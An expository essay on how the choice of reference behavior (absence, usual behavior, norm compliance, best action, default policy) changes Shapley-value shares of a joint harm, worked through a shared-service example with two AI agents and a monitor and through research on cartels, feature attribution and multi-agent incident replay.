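# Choosing the reference behavior for contributors in cooperative harm games

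## Why dividing a joint harm requires a reference behavior

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how to divide the result among the members. Economists have mostly used it to divide gains and costs, such as a partnership's profit or the bill for a shared facility. The same mathematics can divide a harm, such as the pollution of a river by several firms, a cartel's overcharges to its customers, or an injury that a driver caused and a surgeon worsened. A contributor is any person, organization or AI agent whose conduct may have added to such a harm. A cooperative harm game is a model that assigns a harm figure to every group of contributors, so that a rule can divide the total.

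Those figures depend on an assumption that game theory does not supply. Measuring the harm a contributor added requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if that contributor had not taken part. "Not taking part" can mean several things, and the conduct used to represent it is the contributor's reference behavior.

### The game and the division rule

In the standard model, set out in Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007), a coalition is any subset of the players. In a harm game, the players are the contributors, and we imagine a coalition's members acting as they actually did while the others follow their reference behavior. The members need not have agreed to act together or even know of one another. The characteristic function v gives each coalition S the harm v(S) that would result. If N is the set of all contributors, v(N) is the harm when everyone acts as they actually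 did.

The division rule throughout is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, explains it through a random order of arrival. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and charge each with the harm that its arrival adds to the coalition already there. A contributor's share is the average of that charge over all possible orders:

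$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

n is the number of contributors and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before contributor i. With two contributors there are two orders, so each has weight one half.

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) treats cases like that of the driver and the surgeon as successive injuries, where a second wrongdoer aggravates what a first one began. Suppose the driver's carelessness alone would have cost the pedestrian 60, and the surgeon's mistake added 40. Then v(driver) = 60 and v(driver, surgeon) = 100. Without the accident there is no operation, so v(surgeon) = 0. If the driver arrives first, the driver adds 60 and the surgeon 40. If the surgeon arrives first,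 the surgeon adds nothing and the driver adds 100. Averaging over the two orders gives 80 for the driver and 20 for the surgeon. The driver pays for the initial injury and half of the aggravation, because the aggravation needed both of them.

There are good arguments for dividing harm by the Shapley value. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2021) set out three conditions for a fair division among cartel members: the shares add up to the total, firms with identical effects pay the same, and a firm's share depends only on the differences it makes. The economist H. Peyton Young had already proved that only the Shapley value meets all three. It also gives a zero share to a null contributor, one that changes no coalition's harm. Napel and Welter's example is a firm listed by accident as a cartel member in a region where it played no role.

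All these conditions, however, take v as given. They constrain how to divide the harm once every coalition has its figure, but not how to arrive at the figures. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, explicitly separate these steps, first defining the blame of groups and then dividing it among individuals. They note that anyone who prefers a different definition of group blame can still use the Shapley value for the second step.

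### Only one coalition's harm is open to observation

With n contributors, there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. We observe the outcome only for the full set N, so the outcomes for all other coalitions are hypothetical.

The 60 in the driver's case is hypothetical, since the pedestrian's actual loss was 100. It is the loss if the driver had been careless and the surgeon had acted differently, which is most naturally read as operating competently. But suppose we read "without the surgeon" literally, as a hospital with nobody to operate, and suppose the untreated injury would have caused a loss of 130. Then v(driver) = 130, while the other figures stay the same. The surgeon adds nothing when arriving first and −30 when arriving second, so the surgeon's share is −15 and the driver's rises to 115. On this reading, even a botched operation counts in the surgeon's favor. The two readings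 share the same injury and division rule, and differ only in what they assume the surgeon would otherwise have done.

A figure like this is uncertain in two ways. The first is empirical, since we may not know how badly the pedestrian would have fared with a competent surgeon, or with none. Medical evidence can reduce that uncertainty, but it can't decide which of those two outcomes to use in the comparison. Ferey and Dehez restrict their analysis to successive injuries partly because the counterfactuals are easier to know there than when several people cause a harm at the same time. This helps with the empirical uncertainty, but someone still has to choose the comparison. In a malpractice suit, hardly anyone would notice making that choice, because the standard of competent care is so familiar.

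### Staying out of a venture and staying out of a harm

The problem gets less attention in the applications for which economists first built the theory. Kalai describes municipalities that need water purification plants. A plant would cost 20 million dollars for municipality E alone, 30 million for W alone, and 40 million for both together. Under the Shapley value, E pays 15 million and W pays 25 million. This calculation also involves plants that nobody builds, but an engineer can price E's plant without knowing what W would do instead, because it costs 20 million whether W builds its own plant or puts the project off for ten years.

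Business partnerships work similarly, at least in the textbook version. Kalai measures a group of partners by the profit that they could generate on their own. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, defines a coalition's worth as the minimum gain it can realize without the participation of the others. A partner who declines to join takes away capital and labor and has no further effect on the calculation. Serrano points out that this assumes the players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from achieving its payoffs. More general models drop that assumption, but Serrano sets them aside. Real ventures can violate it, for instance when a partner leaves and opens a competing shop.

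When several parties contribute to a harm, those outside a coalition usually keep driving, selling or emitting something, and the harm depends on what they do. Chander and Tulkens examine this problem for cross-border pollution in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*. A group of countries can agree to cut its emissions, but the value of the agreement to them depends on how much the remaining countries emit. Chander and Tulkens therefore conclude that the characteristic function must also reflect the behavior of players outside the coalition.

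A cartel member's measured contribution to the harm can depend heavily on what it is assumed to do outside the cartel. *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (2017), an earlier version of Napel and Welter's study, gives an example with three producers. The goods of firms 1 and 2 are close substitutes, and firm 3's good is a more distant one. Firm 1 charges 44.7 per unit under competition and 82.2 when all three collude, so a customer who bought ten units from it overpaid by 375. Finding firm 3's share of that sum requires the price firm 1 would have charged if only firms 1 and 2 had colluded. Napel and Welter assume that a firm outside the cartel keeps selling and competes for profit. On that assumption, their demand and cost equations give a price of about 72.9, so firm 3's joining raised the price by 9.3. If firm 3 and its product instead vanish from the market, the same equations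 give 82.2, the same price as under the full cartel. Firms 1 and 2 would have had no outside competitor to hold them back, so in this comparison firm 3's joining made no difference to the price.

Competing is the better assumption here because the firms' offense was colluding, not operating. But this assumption about conduct comes from antitrust law. Even the total harm depends on it, because the overcharge of 37.5 per unit is the difference between the price customers paid and the price they would have paid under competition. The European Union's 2014 directive on antitrust damages, which Napel and Welter quote, acknowledges that the comparison is with a situation "by definition hypothetical". They extend this idea from the size of the harm to each firm's contribution, so every partial cartel becomes a separate hypothetical situation.

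### Writing the reference into the game

It helps to make the dependence visible in the notation. Let H be the harm that results from a given combination of conduct, let a be the list of what the contributors actually did, and let r be the reference profile, the list of their reference behaviors. Then

$$v(S) = H(a_S,\, r_{N \setminus S})$$

To compute v(S), members of S keep their actual conduct and everyone else switches to the entry in r. The shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the actual harm minus the harm under the reference profile. This difference is the attributable harm, and it can be smaller than the harm that occurred. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) give the example of an autonomous vehicle at a junction, where turning left makes a late arrival certain and turning right makes it happen with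 probability 0.2. If the vehicle turned left and the reference is a right turn, only 0.8 is attributable to it. Many texts set v(∅) to zero, which amounts to subtracting the harm under r from every coalition's value and leaves the shares unchanged.

Mu and Najib also observe that the strategies of agents outside any coalition are "undefined". They fill this gap by assuming that outsiders act to make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible. Other recent methods for AI agents fill it differently. In *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behavior of several agents, a coalition's value is the outcome when only its members are active. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the successive actions in a recorded run as the players, and replaces actions with alternatives drawn from a baseline policy, a rule for choosing actions that serves as the point of comparison.

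Papers also differ in which agents they count as the coalition. In *Who is Responsible?* (2024), which concerns safety violations by groups of machines, the coalition consists of the agents that switch to a safe policy, while the rest repeat what they did. This reverses the convention above. For a given harm and reference profile, swapping the labels changes only the sign of each share, not its size, so the choice that matters is what the agents switch to.

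### The shared-service example

We can compare the candidate reference behaviors using a small invented example. A shared computer service can handle 80 requests, and each request above 80 causes 1 unit of loss. Two AI agents, A and B, send requests to it, and each has a quota of 40. A third contributor, the monitor M, has a duty to throttle traffic above 80, which would prevent all loss.

| Contributor | What it did | What it usually does | What the rules require |
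|---|---|---|---|
| A | sent 60 requests | sends 60 | at most 40 |
| B | sent 40 requests | sends 20 | at most 40 |
| M | stayed silent | stays silent | throttle traffic above 80 |

The service received 100 requests, and the loss was 20.

In this example, breaking a rule does not coincide with departing from habit. A broke its quota by doing what it always does. B kept to its quota while sending twice its usual traffic. M neglected its duty by doing nothing, as it usually does. To calculate the harm of the coalition of A and B, we have to decide what M does outside it. The loss is 20 if M is silent and zero if M throttles. We cannot treat M as absent, as we could a municipality that stays out of a joint plant, because M contributed to the harm by staying silent.

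Five candidates for the reference behavior come up repeatedly, and they lead to different shares for A, B and M:

- Under the absence reference, the contributor is out of the picture, silent or doing nothing.
- Under the usual-behavior reference, the contributor does what it, or others like it, typically does.
- Under the norm-compliance reference, the contributor does what a law, rule, role or instruction requires of it.
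- Under the best-action reference, the contributors outside the coalition do whatever would make the harm smallest.
- Under a default policy, the contributor follows a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in each situation when nobody has chosen anything else.

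## How the reference changes each contributor's share

Once every contributor has a reference, the rest is arithmetic. We treat the reference profile r as a fixed list and count each coalition's harm from the level that r would have produced:

$$v(S) = H(a_S,\, r_{N \setminus S}) - H(r)$$

This is the earlier formula with v(∅) set to zero, which leaves the shares unchanged. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the same step to simplify its statement of the axioms.

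Machine learning researchers use the same construction to explain a model's prediction. They treat the input features, such as a loan applicant's age and income, as players and use the Shapley value to divide the model's score among them. Most models can't run with the income missing, so researchers have to supply a value in its place. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, take the replacement values from a second input, the reference, and call the result a single-reference game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the method Baseline Shapley. If we replace features with contributors and the score with harm, we get the formula above, and the mathematics is unchanged.

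The reference also changes how the shares should be interpreted. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats the shares in a game with reference input r as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where f is the model and x is the actual input. In a harm game, the question is why the harm was H(a) rather than H(r).

### The shared-service example in full

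A sent 60 requests, B sent 40 and the monitor M stayed silent, for a loss of 20. Under norm compliance, the reference is 40 requests for each agent and throttling for M. For the coalition of A and M, A sends 60, M is silent, and B, outside the coalition, sends its quota of 40. That makes 100 requests with no throttling, so the loss is 20. For the coalition of A and B, the traffic is the same, but M is outside the coalition and throttles, so the loss is zero.

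Here is the loss for all eight coalitions under five reference profiles, before subtracting H(r). Each profile lists A, B and M in that order.

| Who acts as they actually did | Absence (0, 0, silent) | Norm compliance (40, 40, throttle) | Usual behavior (60, 20, silent) | Best action (0, 0, throttle) | Standard agent (50, 50, silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
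| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A and B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A and M | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B and M | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| all three | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under the best-action reference, the outsiders' least harmful actions can in general vary with the coalition. In this example, no outsiders' actions do less harm than agents sending nothing and the monitor throttling, whatever the coalition, so we can use one fixed profile. The last column is a variant of the absence reference that replaces each contributor with a standard substitute, either an agent that sends 50 requests or a monitor that stays silent. The default-policy reference has no column because its entries depend on which policy is chosen. A policy under which the agents send 40 requests and the monitor throttles would give the same entries as the norm-compliance column.

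Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives the shares:

| Reference | A | B | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Norm compliance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Usual behavior | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Best action | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 20 |
| Standard agent | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Under absence, neither agent overloads the service alone, so whichever joins second adds the whole loss of 20. Each is second in half of the orders, so they split the loss equally. Under norm compliance, the loss requires both A's excess traffic and M's silence, so A and M split it equally. Under usual behavior, B's extra 20 requests are the only departure from the reference. Under the best-action reference, the loss appears only when all three have joined, so the last to join adds 20. Each is last in a third of the orders, so the three split the loss equally. With standard agents as the reference,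 the service would have lost 20 anyway, though A sent ten more requests than the standard agent in its place and B sent ten fewer.

B's share runs from −10 to 20, although nothing about the incident or the division rule has changed.

### Conduct that matches the reference earns a zero share

If contributor i did exactly what its reference prescribes, so that aᵢ = rᵢ, then adding i to a coalition replaces its reference conduct with identical conduct, and the harm stays the same. This holds for every coalition, so i is a null contributor and its share is zero.

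That is why A's and M's shares are zero under the usual-behavior reference, despite the broken quota and the neglected duty. M's share is also zero under the absence reference, because M's absence means silence.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* shows the same effect with credit instead of harm. An agent in a small grid world must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it does so in 13 steps. When the baseline policy picks actions at random, the credit is nearly even across the steps. When the baseline heads for the goal by the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost nothing, because the baseline would have taken them too. The credit is then split equally among picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline could not match.

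An analyst can use this property on purpose. For a loan applicant whom a lender has turned down, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant. This removes age from the explanation, where it would be of little use because the applicant can't change it. The same choice is much harder to justify in a harm game, because setting a contributor's reference equal to its actual conduct guarantees it a share of zero, whatever it did.

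### The total depends on the reference too

The shares add up to the attributable harm, H(a) − H(r). In any order of arrival, the amounts that the contributors add sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is the attributable harm, because the intermediate values cancel. Each contributor's share is the average of the amounts they add across the orders, so the shares have the same sum.

Harm that would have occurred under r anyway is therefore assigned to no contributor. In the standard-agent row, that is the entire loss of 20. If the shares in that row were treated as payments, A would pay 10 to B, and whoever suffered the loss would recover nothing.

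This subtraction is easy to overlook. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy, a stock market and a social network populated by AI agents, and divide the risk of an extreme event, such as a market crash, among the agents' individual actions. In the main text, they describe the shares as adding up to the final risk. In the appendix, they define that total as the measured risk minus the risk in a second run, in which a safe action replaces every action. The two descriptions agree only if the safe run has no risk. In the simulated economy, risk is measured by how erratic inflation is, and the safe action is to work and consume at a rate of 0.8. Inflation could still vary if every agent did that. The simulation registers an extreme event when measured risk passes a threshold, so the shares for such an event could add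 up to less than the threshold.

### One contributor's reference can alter another's share

There is a special case in which each contributor's share depends on its own conduct and reference alone. Suppose harm is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each contributor:

$$H(x) = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$$

When i joins any coalition, only its own term changes, so it always adds hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(rᵢ). That difference is i's share, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's reference. In the standard-agent column, for example, traffic stays above 80 in every combination, so each request adds exactly 1 unit of harm and A's share is 60 − 50 = 10. If B's substitute sent 45 requests instead of 50, A's share would still be 10.

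Without additivity this independence fails. With two contributors, the first one's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H(a_1, r_2) - H(r_1, r_2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H(a_1, a_2) - H(r_1, a_2)\bigr]$$

The other contributor's reference, r₂, appears only in the first bracket. For the share not to depend on r₂, whatever the two contributors did, that bracket must stay the same as r₂ varies. The first contributor's effect on the harm therefore must not depend on what the second one does, which is what additivity means.

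Most joint harms that people argue about are not additive, since a division rule would hardly be needed if each party's effect were separate from everyone else's. In the shared service, the effects interact because there is a capacity limit and a monitor that can cancel the whole loss.

Under norm compliance, the shares of A, B and M are 10, 0 and 10. Suppose B's reference falls from 40 requests to 0, while A's stays at 40 and M's is still to throttle. When the coalition contains only A and M, B now sends nothing, so total requests fall from 100 to 60. That is within capacity, so the coalition's loss drops from 20 to zero. It now takes all three contributors to cause the loss, and their shares become 6.67 each. A's share falls by a third, although neither its conduct nor its reference has changed. The total is still 20, so B's share rises by as much as A's and M's fall combined.

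If B's reference is anywhere from 0 to 20 requests, A, B and M each have a share of 6.67. Between 20 and 40, each additional request in the reference lowers B's share by a third of a unit and raises A's and M's by a sixth each. A therefore has a stake in the choice of B's reference, even though it seems to concern only B. A owes 10 if the reference is B's quota of 40, but 6.67 if it is B's habit of sending 20. In a real dispute, we should expect A's side to produce evidence about B's habits.

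This also means that the reference we choose for one contributor can change another contributor's share. A company might naturally set one agent's reference from its logs and another's from its contract, with different people responsible for each, but either decision can affect both agents' shares.

### Negative shares

A contributor's share is negative when its actual conduct, on average, lowered the harm compared with its reference. Examples are B's −10 in the standard-agent row and the botched operation in the first section when the alternative was no surgeon.

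A contributor's share can't be negative if moving that contributor from its reference to its actual conduct never lowers the harm, whatever the others are doing. Traditional cost sharing always meets this condition. Sundararajan and Najmi define a cost-sharing problem as one where the reference is zero for everyone, actual demands are zero or more, and cost never falls as demand rises. Harm games don't always meet it, because a contributor may have done less than its reference, as B did when the substitute sent 50.

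The same test reveals an error in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper. They consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with actual values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero for both, and report Baseline Shapley shares of 2.5 and −1.5. But the minimum never falls when either number rises, so neither share can be negative. By their formula, min(5, 0) and min(0, 1) are both 0, so the value of 1 appears only when both numbers are present, and each share is 0.5. We get their figures if we delete an absent number instead of setting it to zero, so that the minimum of 5 on its own is 5. They appear to have confused deleting a contributor with setting its conduct to zero, which are different ways of representing absence.

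Signs also matter when the reference is a range of conduct rather than a single action. Merrick and Taly prove that if we draw the reference from a probability distribution, each contributor's share is the average of its shares in the single-reference games. Suppose B's usual traffic were 0 requests on half of all days and 80 on the other half, with A and M still at their usual conduct. B sent 40 requests, so its share is 20 compared with a quiet day and −40 compared with a busy one, which averages to −10. If we had averaged the traffic first, B's reference would have been the 40 requests it sent, and its share would have been zero.

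A contributor's average share over many references can hide large shares of opposite sign. In a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, because its positive and negative shares nearly cancelled. Yet in over 60 percent of the single-reference games, it had the largest share of any feature in absolute size.

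### Why the Shapley axioms cannot choose the reference

The first section covered three of the four axioms usually cited for the Shapley value: those on the total, identical effects and null contributors. The fourth requires that when we add two games, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of their shares in the two games. All four apply only once v is fixed, so they don't narrow the choice of r.

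Sundararajan and Najmi describe the axioms as conditional statements that if the game has one property, the shares must have another. The reference determines which of these properties the game has. A and B have identical effects under absence, A and M under norm compliance, and all three under best action. B is null under norm compliance, while A and M are null under usual behavior. Every row of the table of shares satisfies all four axioms for its own game, so no axiom is a reason to reject any row.

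Methods can divide different totals and still meet the requirement that shares add up to the total. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the amount by which a group of agents fell short of the best it could have achieved. Tang and colleagues divide the excess over a safe run. Both groups correctly prove that their shares add up to the total they divide.

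Merrick and Taly illustrate this with an invented hiring program for a moving company, which recommends only men who are good lifters and gives one such man a score of 1. The program treats the two features identically, so equal shares seem appropriate. One method, KernelSHAP, draws its references from the pool of applicants, of whom 90 percent are men and half are good lifters. It assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Another method, which draws reference values evenly from all the possibilities, assigns 0.375 to each. Both sets of shares are exact Shapley values. Being male looks unimportant under KernelSHAP mainly because nearly all the applicants are men. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this kind of variation makes the Shapley value's uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models. That conclusion is too strong for a harm game with an agreed reference, where the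 result still singles out one division, although it doesn't help people agree on the reference.

Adding axioms of the same type doesn't determine the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms. One of these requires that the choice of units make no difference, so a temperature should get the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. But this axiom assumes that we convert the baseline along with the data, so we still have to supply the baseline.

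Setting everything to zero doesn't avoid the choice either, because what zero means depends on how the data is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which, with an all-zeros baseline, the share for being male is 0 under one numerical coding of gender and −10 under another. The shared service has the same problem. If the log records requests sent and marks a silent monitor as 0, an all-zeros reference is the absence reference, and the shares are 10, 10 and 0. If the log records requests above quota and marks a failure to throttle as 1, all zeros means norm compliance, and the shares are 10, 0 and 10. Whoever designed the log has chosen the reference, probably without knowing it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point.

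We also can't pick a convenient reference and correct for neglected alternatives afterwards. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study credit for work that its creator could have produced in several ways, such as software built on an existing library or written from scratch. They prove that if the credits add up to the total value and combine additively across games, then credit for the version actually produced can't depend on the value of the other versions. Their theorem covers only games where adding a player never lowers the value and no credit is negative, so it doesn't apply to the standard-agent row. They also note that we can still use counterfactuals to define the game itself. So for harm games within the theorem's scope, if we think it matters that M could easily have throttled, we have to build that into v.

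*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) does add an axiom that selects the reference, but the choice depends on who asks for the explanation. The axiom requires the reference that best serves that person's decisions, given their beliefs and preferences. Two loan applicants with identical records might receive different explanations because one would rather go back to school and the other would rather save. This makes sense when the explanation is for one person, but a division of harm has several parties with opposed interests. In the shared service, A would choose usual behavior, under which it owes nothing, and B would choose the standard agent, under which it is owed 10. M would accept any reference in which it stays silent.

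## Absence as the reference: removal, inaction and replacement

Absence looks like the reference that needs the least defending. To find out what a contributor added to a harm, take it away and see what changes. We need no record of its habits and no rulebook. The trouble is that something has to happen in the place the contributor occupied. Researchers have done four different things there and described all of them as leaving the contributor out:

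| Operation | What happens to the contributor | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | it no longer exists in the system | how the others choose their actions, but not always their surroundings |
| Idleness | it stays in place and does nothing | its position, its permissions and any resources it holds |
| Random action | it stays in place and picks actions by chance | its position and its list of possible actions |
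| Substitution | someone or something else fills its role | the role, and what the others expect from it |

Suppose the shared service reserves some capacity for each agent on its list. B can use A's portion if we delete A from the list, but not if A stays on the list and sends nothing. If A acted at random, it might send more than the 60 requests it actually sent. If we replace A with a substitute, the number of requests depends on what we assume the substitute would do. Similarly, the surgeon's share was positive when compared with a competent substitute and negative when compared with an empty operating room.

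### Difference rewards

Computer scientists met this choice early, when they were training groups of agents to pursue a common goal. If every agent receives the whole group's score as its reward, an agent in a large group can hardly tell whether its own action helped. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (2001), give each agent a more informative reward, the group's score minus the score with that agent's action swapped for a fixed one:

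$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i},\, c_i)$$

G is the group's score, a₋ᵢ lists the actual actions of every agent except i, and cᵢ is the fixed action. Wolpert and Tumer call replacing agent i's action with cᵢ "clamping". Rewards of this form are now called difference rewards, but they named their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

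When Wolpert and Tumer clamp an agent, they change the recorded values for that agent and whatever its conduct influenced, and leave everything else as recorded, even if that combination could never have occurred. They call the operation "fictional" and do not rerun the system to see how the other agents would have responded. They count this as a strength, because it lets them compute the reward without a model of how the system behaves.

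In a harm game with the absence reference, D is the harm that a contributor adds when it arrives last. In the shared service, D is 20 for A and 20 for B, because removing either one eliminates the loss. These values add up to 40, twice the actual loss, so they can't serve as shares of it.

The fixed action can be almost anything. Wolpert and Tumer's test case is a bar that people enjoy when it is neither empty nor packed. Each of 60 agents picks one night of the week, and a night with $y$ visitors produces enjoyment of $y\,e^{-y/3}$, highest at three visitors. Wolpert and Tumer tried clamping an agent's action to staying at home, to attending all seven nights, and to an average action that puts a fraction of a visit on every night.

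Whether an agent did harm or good can depend on the clamp. Suppose a smaller group has four visitors every night. By their formula, an agent that came on Monday lowered the week's enjoyment by 0.05 compared with staying at home, because four is slightly too many. The same agent raised it by 0.66 compared with coming every night, and by 0.03 compared with the average action.

None of this is a problem for training, where an agent only has to learn which of its options is better. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so every clamp ranks the agent's options in the same order as the group's score does, and designers can pick whichever clamp makes learning easiest. In the bar experiments, clamping to the average action led to the best possible result, and clamping to staying at home led to a fairly good one. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), also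 by Wolpert and Tumer, notes that a null action often amounts to removing the agent, but recommends a clamp close to the agent's expected action. The choice of clamp does matter to someone who has to pay for a harm, because the amount they owe includes the subtracted term.

### Three ways of excluding an agent from a simulation

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared methods of excluding an agent from a coalition. They trained agents by trial and error in two simulated worlds. In one, three predators chase a faster prey. In the other, Harvest, six agents pick apples on a small map, and trees that they strip bare stop producing. The study divided a team's reward rather than a harm, but it also required a choice about how to treat an agent outside the coalition.

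An excluded agent stayed on the map and either took its actions from a randomly chosen member of the coalition ("replace"), acted at random, or did nothing ("no-op", short for no operation). To estimate each agent's share, Heuillet and colleagues drew 1,000 random coalitions and ran the simulation with and without that agent. For five Harvest agents, this took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

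In Harvest, agents' shares under no-op differed from those under random action by 73.1 reward units on average, while shares under random action and "replace" differed by 20.5. The six agents together earned about 450, or 75 each on average, so the difference between no-op and random action was about as large as an average agent's entire share. The agents still kept the same relative order under all three methods.

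Heuillet and colleagues prefer no-op and call it the most "faithful" method because, they say, the damage done by randomly moving agents lowers the shares. These agents bump into the edge of the map or kill trees, and the damage affects most of the sampled coalitions.

The damage is a good reason to be wary of random action, but it does not explain the lower shares well. The shares must add up to the full team's reward minus the reward when every agent is excluded, and the full team's reward is the same under every method. If random agents only did damage, six of them would earn less than six idle agents, so the shares would be higher on average. The lower shares suggest that random agents also picked many apples, which idle agents never do. This assumes that the sampled shares were close to the exact ones. Heuillet and colleagues checked this in the predator world with equal speeds, where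 the sampled shares were within 5 percent of the exact ones on average.

No-op measures what an agent contributed compared with doing nothing. Calling this measure "faithful" to the agent's true contribution also assumes that doing nothing is the right comparison, which is what we are trying to decide.

Heuillet and colleagues actually deleted an agent once in the study. The sixth Harvest agent had a share near zero and was wandering around without picking anything. After they took it off the map, the team still earned about 450, and the other agents' shares barely changed. On a map with narrow passages, an idle agent could have blocked the others, and deleting it would then have given a different result from leaving it idle.

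I would not count on the ranks being so stable elsewhere, because the Harvest agents all had the same training and job. A, B and M have different roles, and their order in the earlier table of shares changes with the reference.

### Removing an agent from a language-model workflow

A simulation can run the same game thousands of times, but an investigator usually has one incident and one record of it. The contributors may be language models that write messages to one another, with each message becoming part of what later agents read. If we remove a message, every agent that would have read it may write something different, which changes what the agents after it read. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can drift away from the original even if nobody removes anything.

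*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) limits the drift by keeping the original messages up to the excluded agent's first turn. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages with their random seeds frozen, and the excluded agent follows a fixed baseline. The baseline may be a no-op, the output of a frozen reference model, or "masked propagation", which presumably hides the excluded agent's messages from the others.

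Silencing an agent and replacing it with a frozen model are not interchangeable, though Yang and colleagues present them that way. In their example, a planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a second agent queries the database and a third interprets the results. If the planner is silent, the others have no plan. If a frozen model fills in, they have a plan, perhaps a decent one, and the real planner's share shrinks accordingly. Yang and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't know by how much. They use Shapley shares only for successful runs. A failed run scores zero, which leaves no total to divide, so they look for the first error instead.

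*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) deals with harm directly. It is a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, so that investigators can later work out who caused an incident. To remove an agent, the investigator replays the record and suppresses that agent's calls. Later steps then receive nothing from those calls, not even an error message.

A language model reads error messages and reacts to them. An agent that reads "security check failed" might stop or ask a person for help, whereas it might carry on if it found no mention of a security check. Replacing a contributor with errors would therefore compare the incident with a world where the contributor visibly failed, rather than one where it took no part.

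HANSARD defines v(S) as the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator suppresses every agent in S. This reverses the convention used here but leaves the shares unchanged, as long as the other agents respond in the same way under both conventions.

Sardianos and colleagues then distinguish two versions of the comparison. In one, the remaining agents are free to act again and make up for the missing agent. In the other, the investigator pins some of them to their recorded actions. Suppose agent C approved a faulty payment, and agent D is a backup that would have approved it if C had been silent. Suppressing C changes nothing if D is free to respond, because D approves the payment, but it prevents the payment if the investigator pins D to its recorded inaction.

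If D's behavior is held fixed, C bears the whole harm. If D's behavior is free to vary, only suppressing both agents prevents the harm, so each agent's share is half, even though D never touched the payment.

This is consistent with the rule that conduct matching the reference earns a zero share, because once the agents can respond, the game compares their policies rather than their recorded actions. D did nothing, but its policy was to approve whenever C was silent, which differs from a policy of silence. Whether D should pay depends on whether we divide the harm by what the agents did or by what they were ready to do. For compensation after an incident, I think the pinned version, which uses what they did, is easier to defend. An engineer who wants to prevent the next faulty payment also needs to know about D's policy.

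Both versions need a trustworthy replay, which is hard to get. HANSARD would store the random seeds, the model versions and every response from an outside tool. If a provider quietly updates its model, the replay may no longer be evidence about the incident, and Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold any causal finding. They call the question of when a replay is valid "the largest single gap" in their work, which is not yet a working system but a design. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) add that text records alone can't restore hidden state or undo irreversible operations. If the original run deleted a database, the rerun needs a copy from before the deletion.

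### Reading shares from the record

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to avoid reruns altogether. They start with one recorded run and a scoring sheet for its output, which might award points for a correct diagnosis. A language model traces each scoring item back through the messages to the statements that support it and records which agent produced each step. It then lists the groups of agents whose steps suffice for that item. Jiang and colleagues then apply the Shapley formula.

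In one of their examples, agent A extracts a patient's signs and symptoms, and agent B infers a heart attack from them. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's record. The diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either A and B together or C alone can support it. C gets 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each.

A test on 50 medical questions compared the method with exact Shapley values, calculated by scoring every subset of three agents. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the method scored 0.814, removing one agent at a time scored 0.575, and asking a language model for an overall judgment scored 0.479. The method needed 85.7 percent fewer model calls than the exact calculation.

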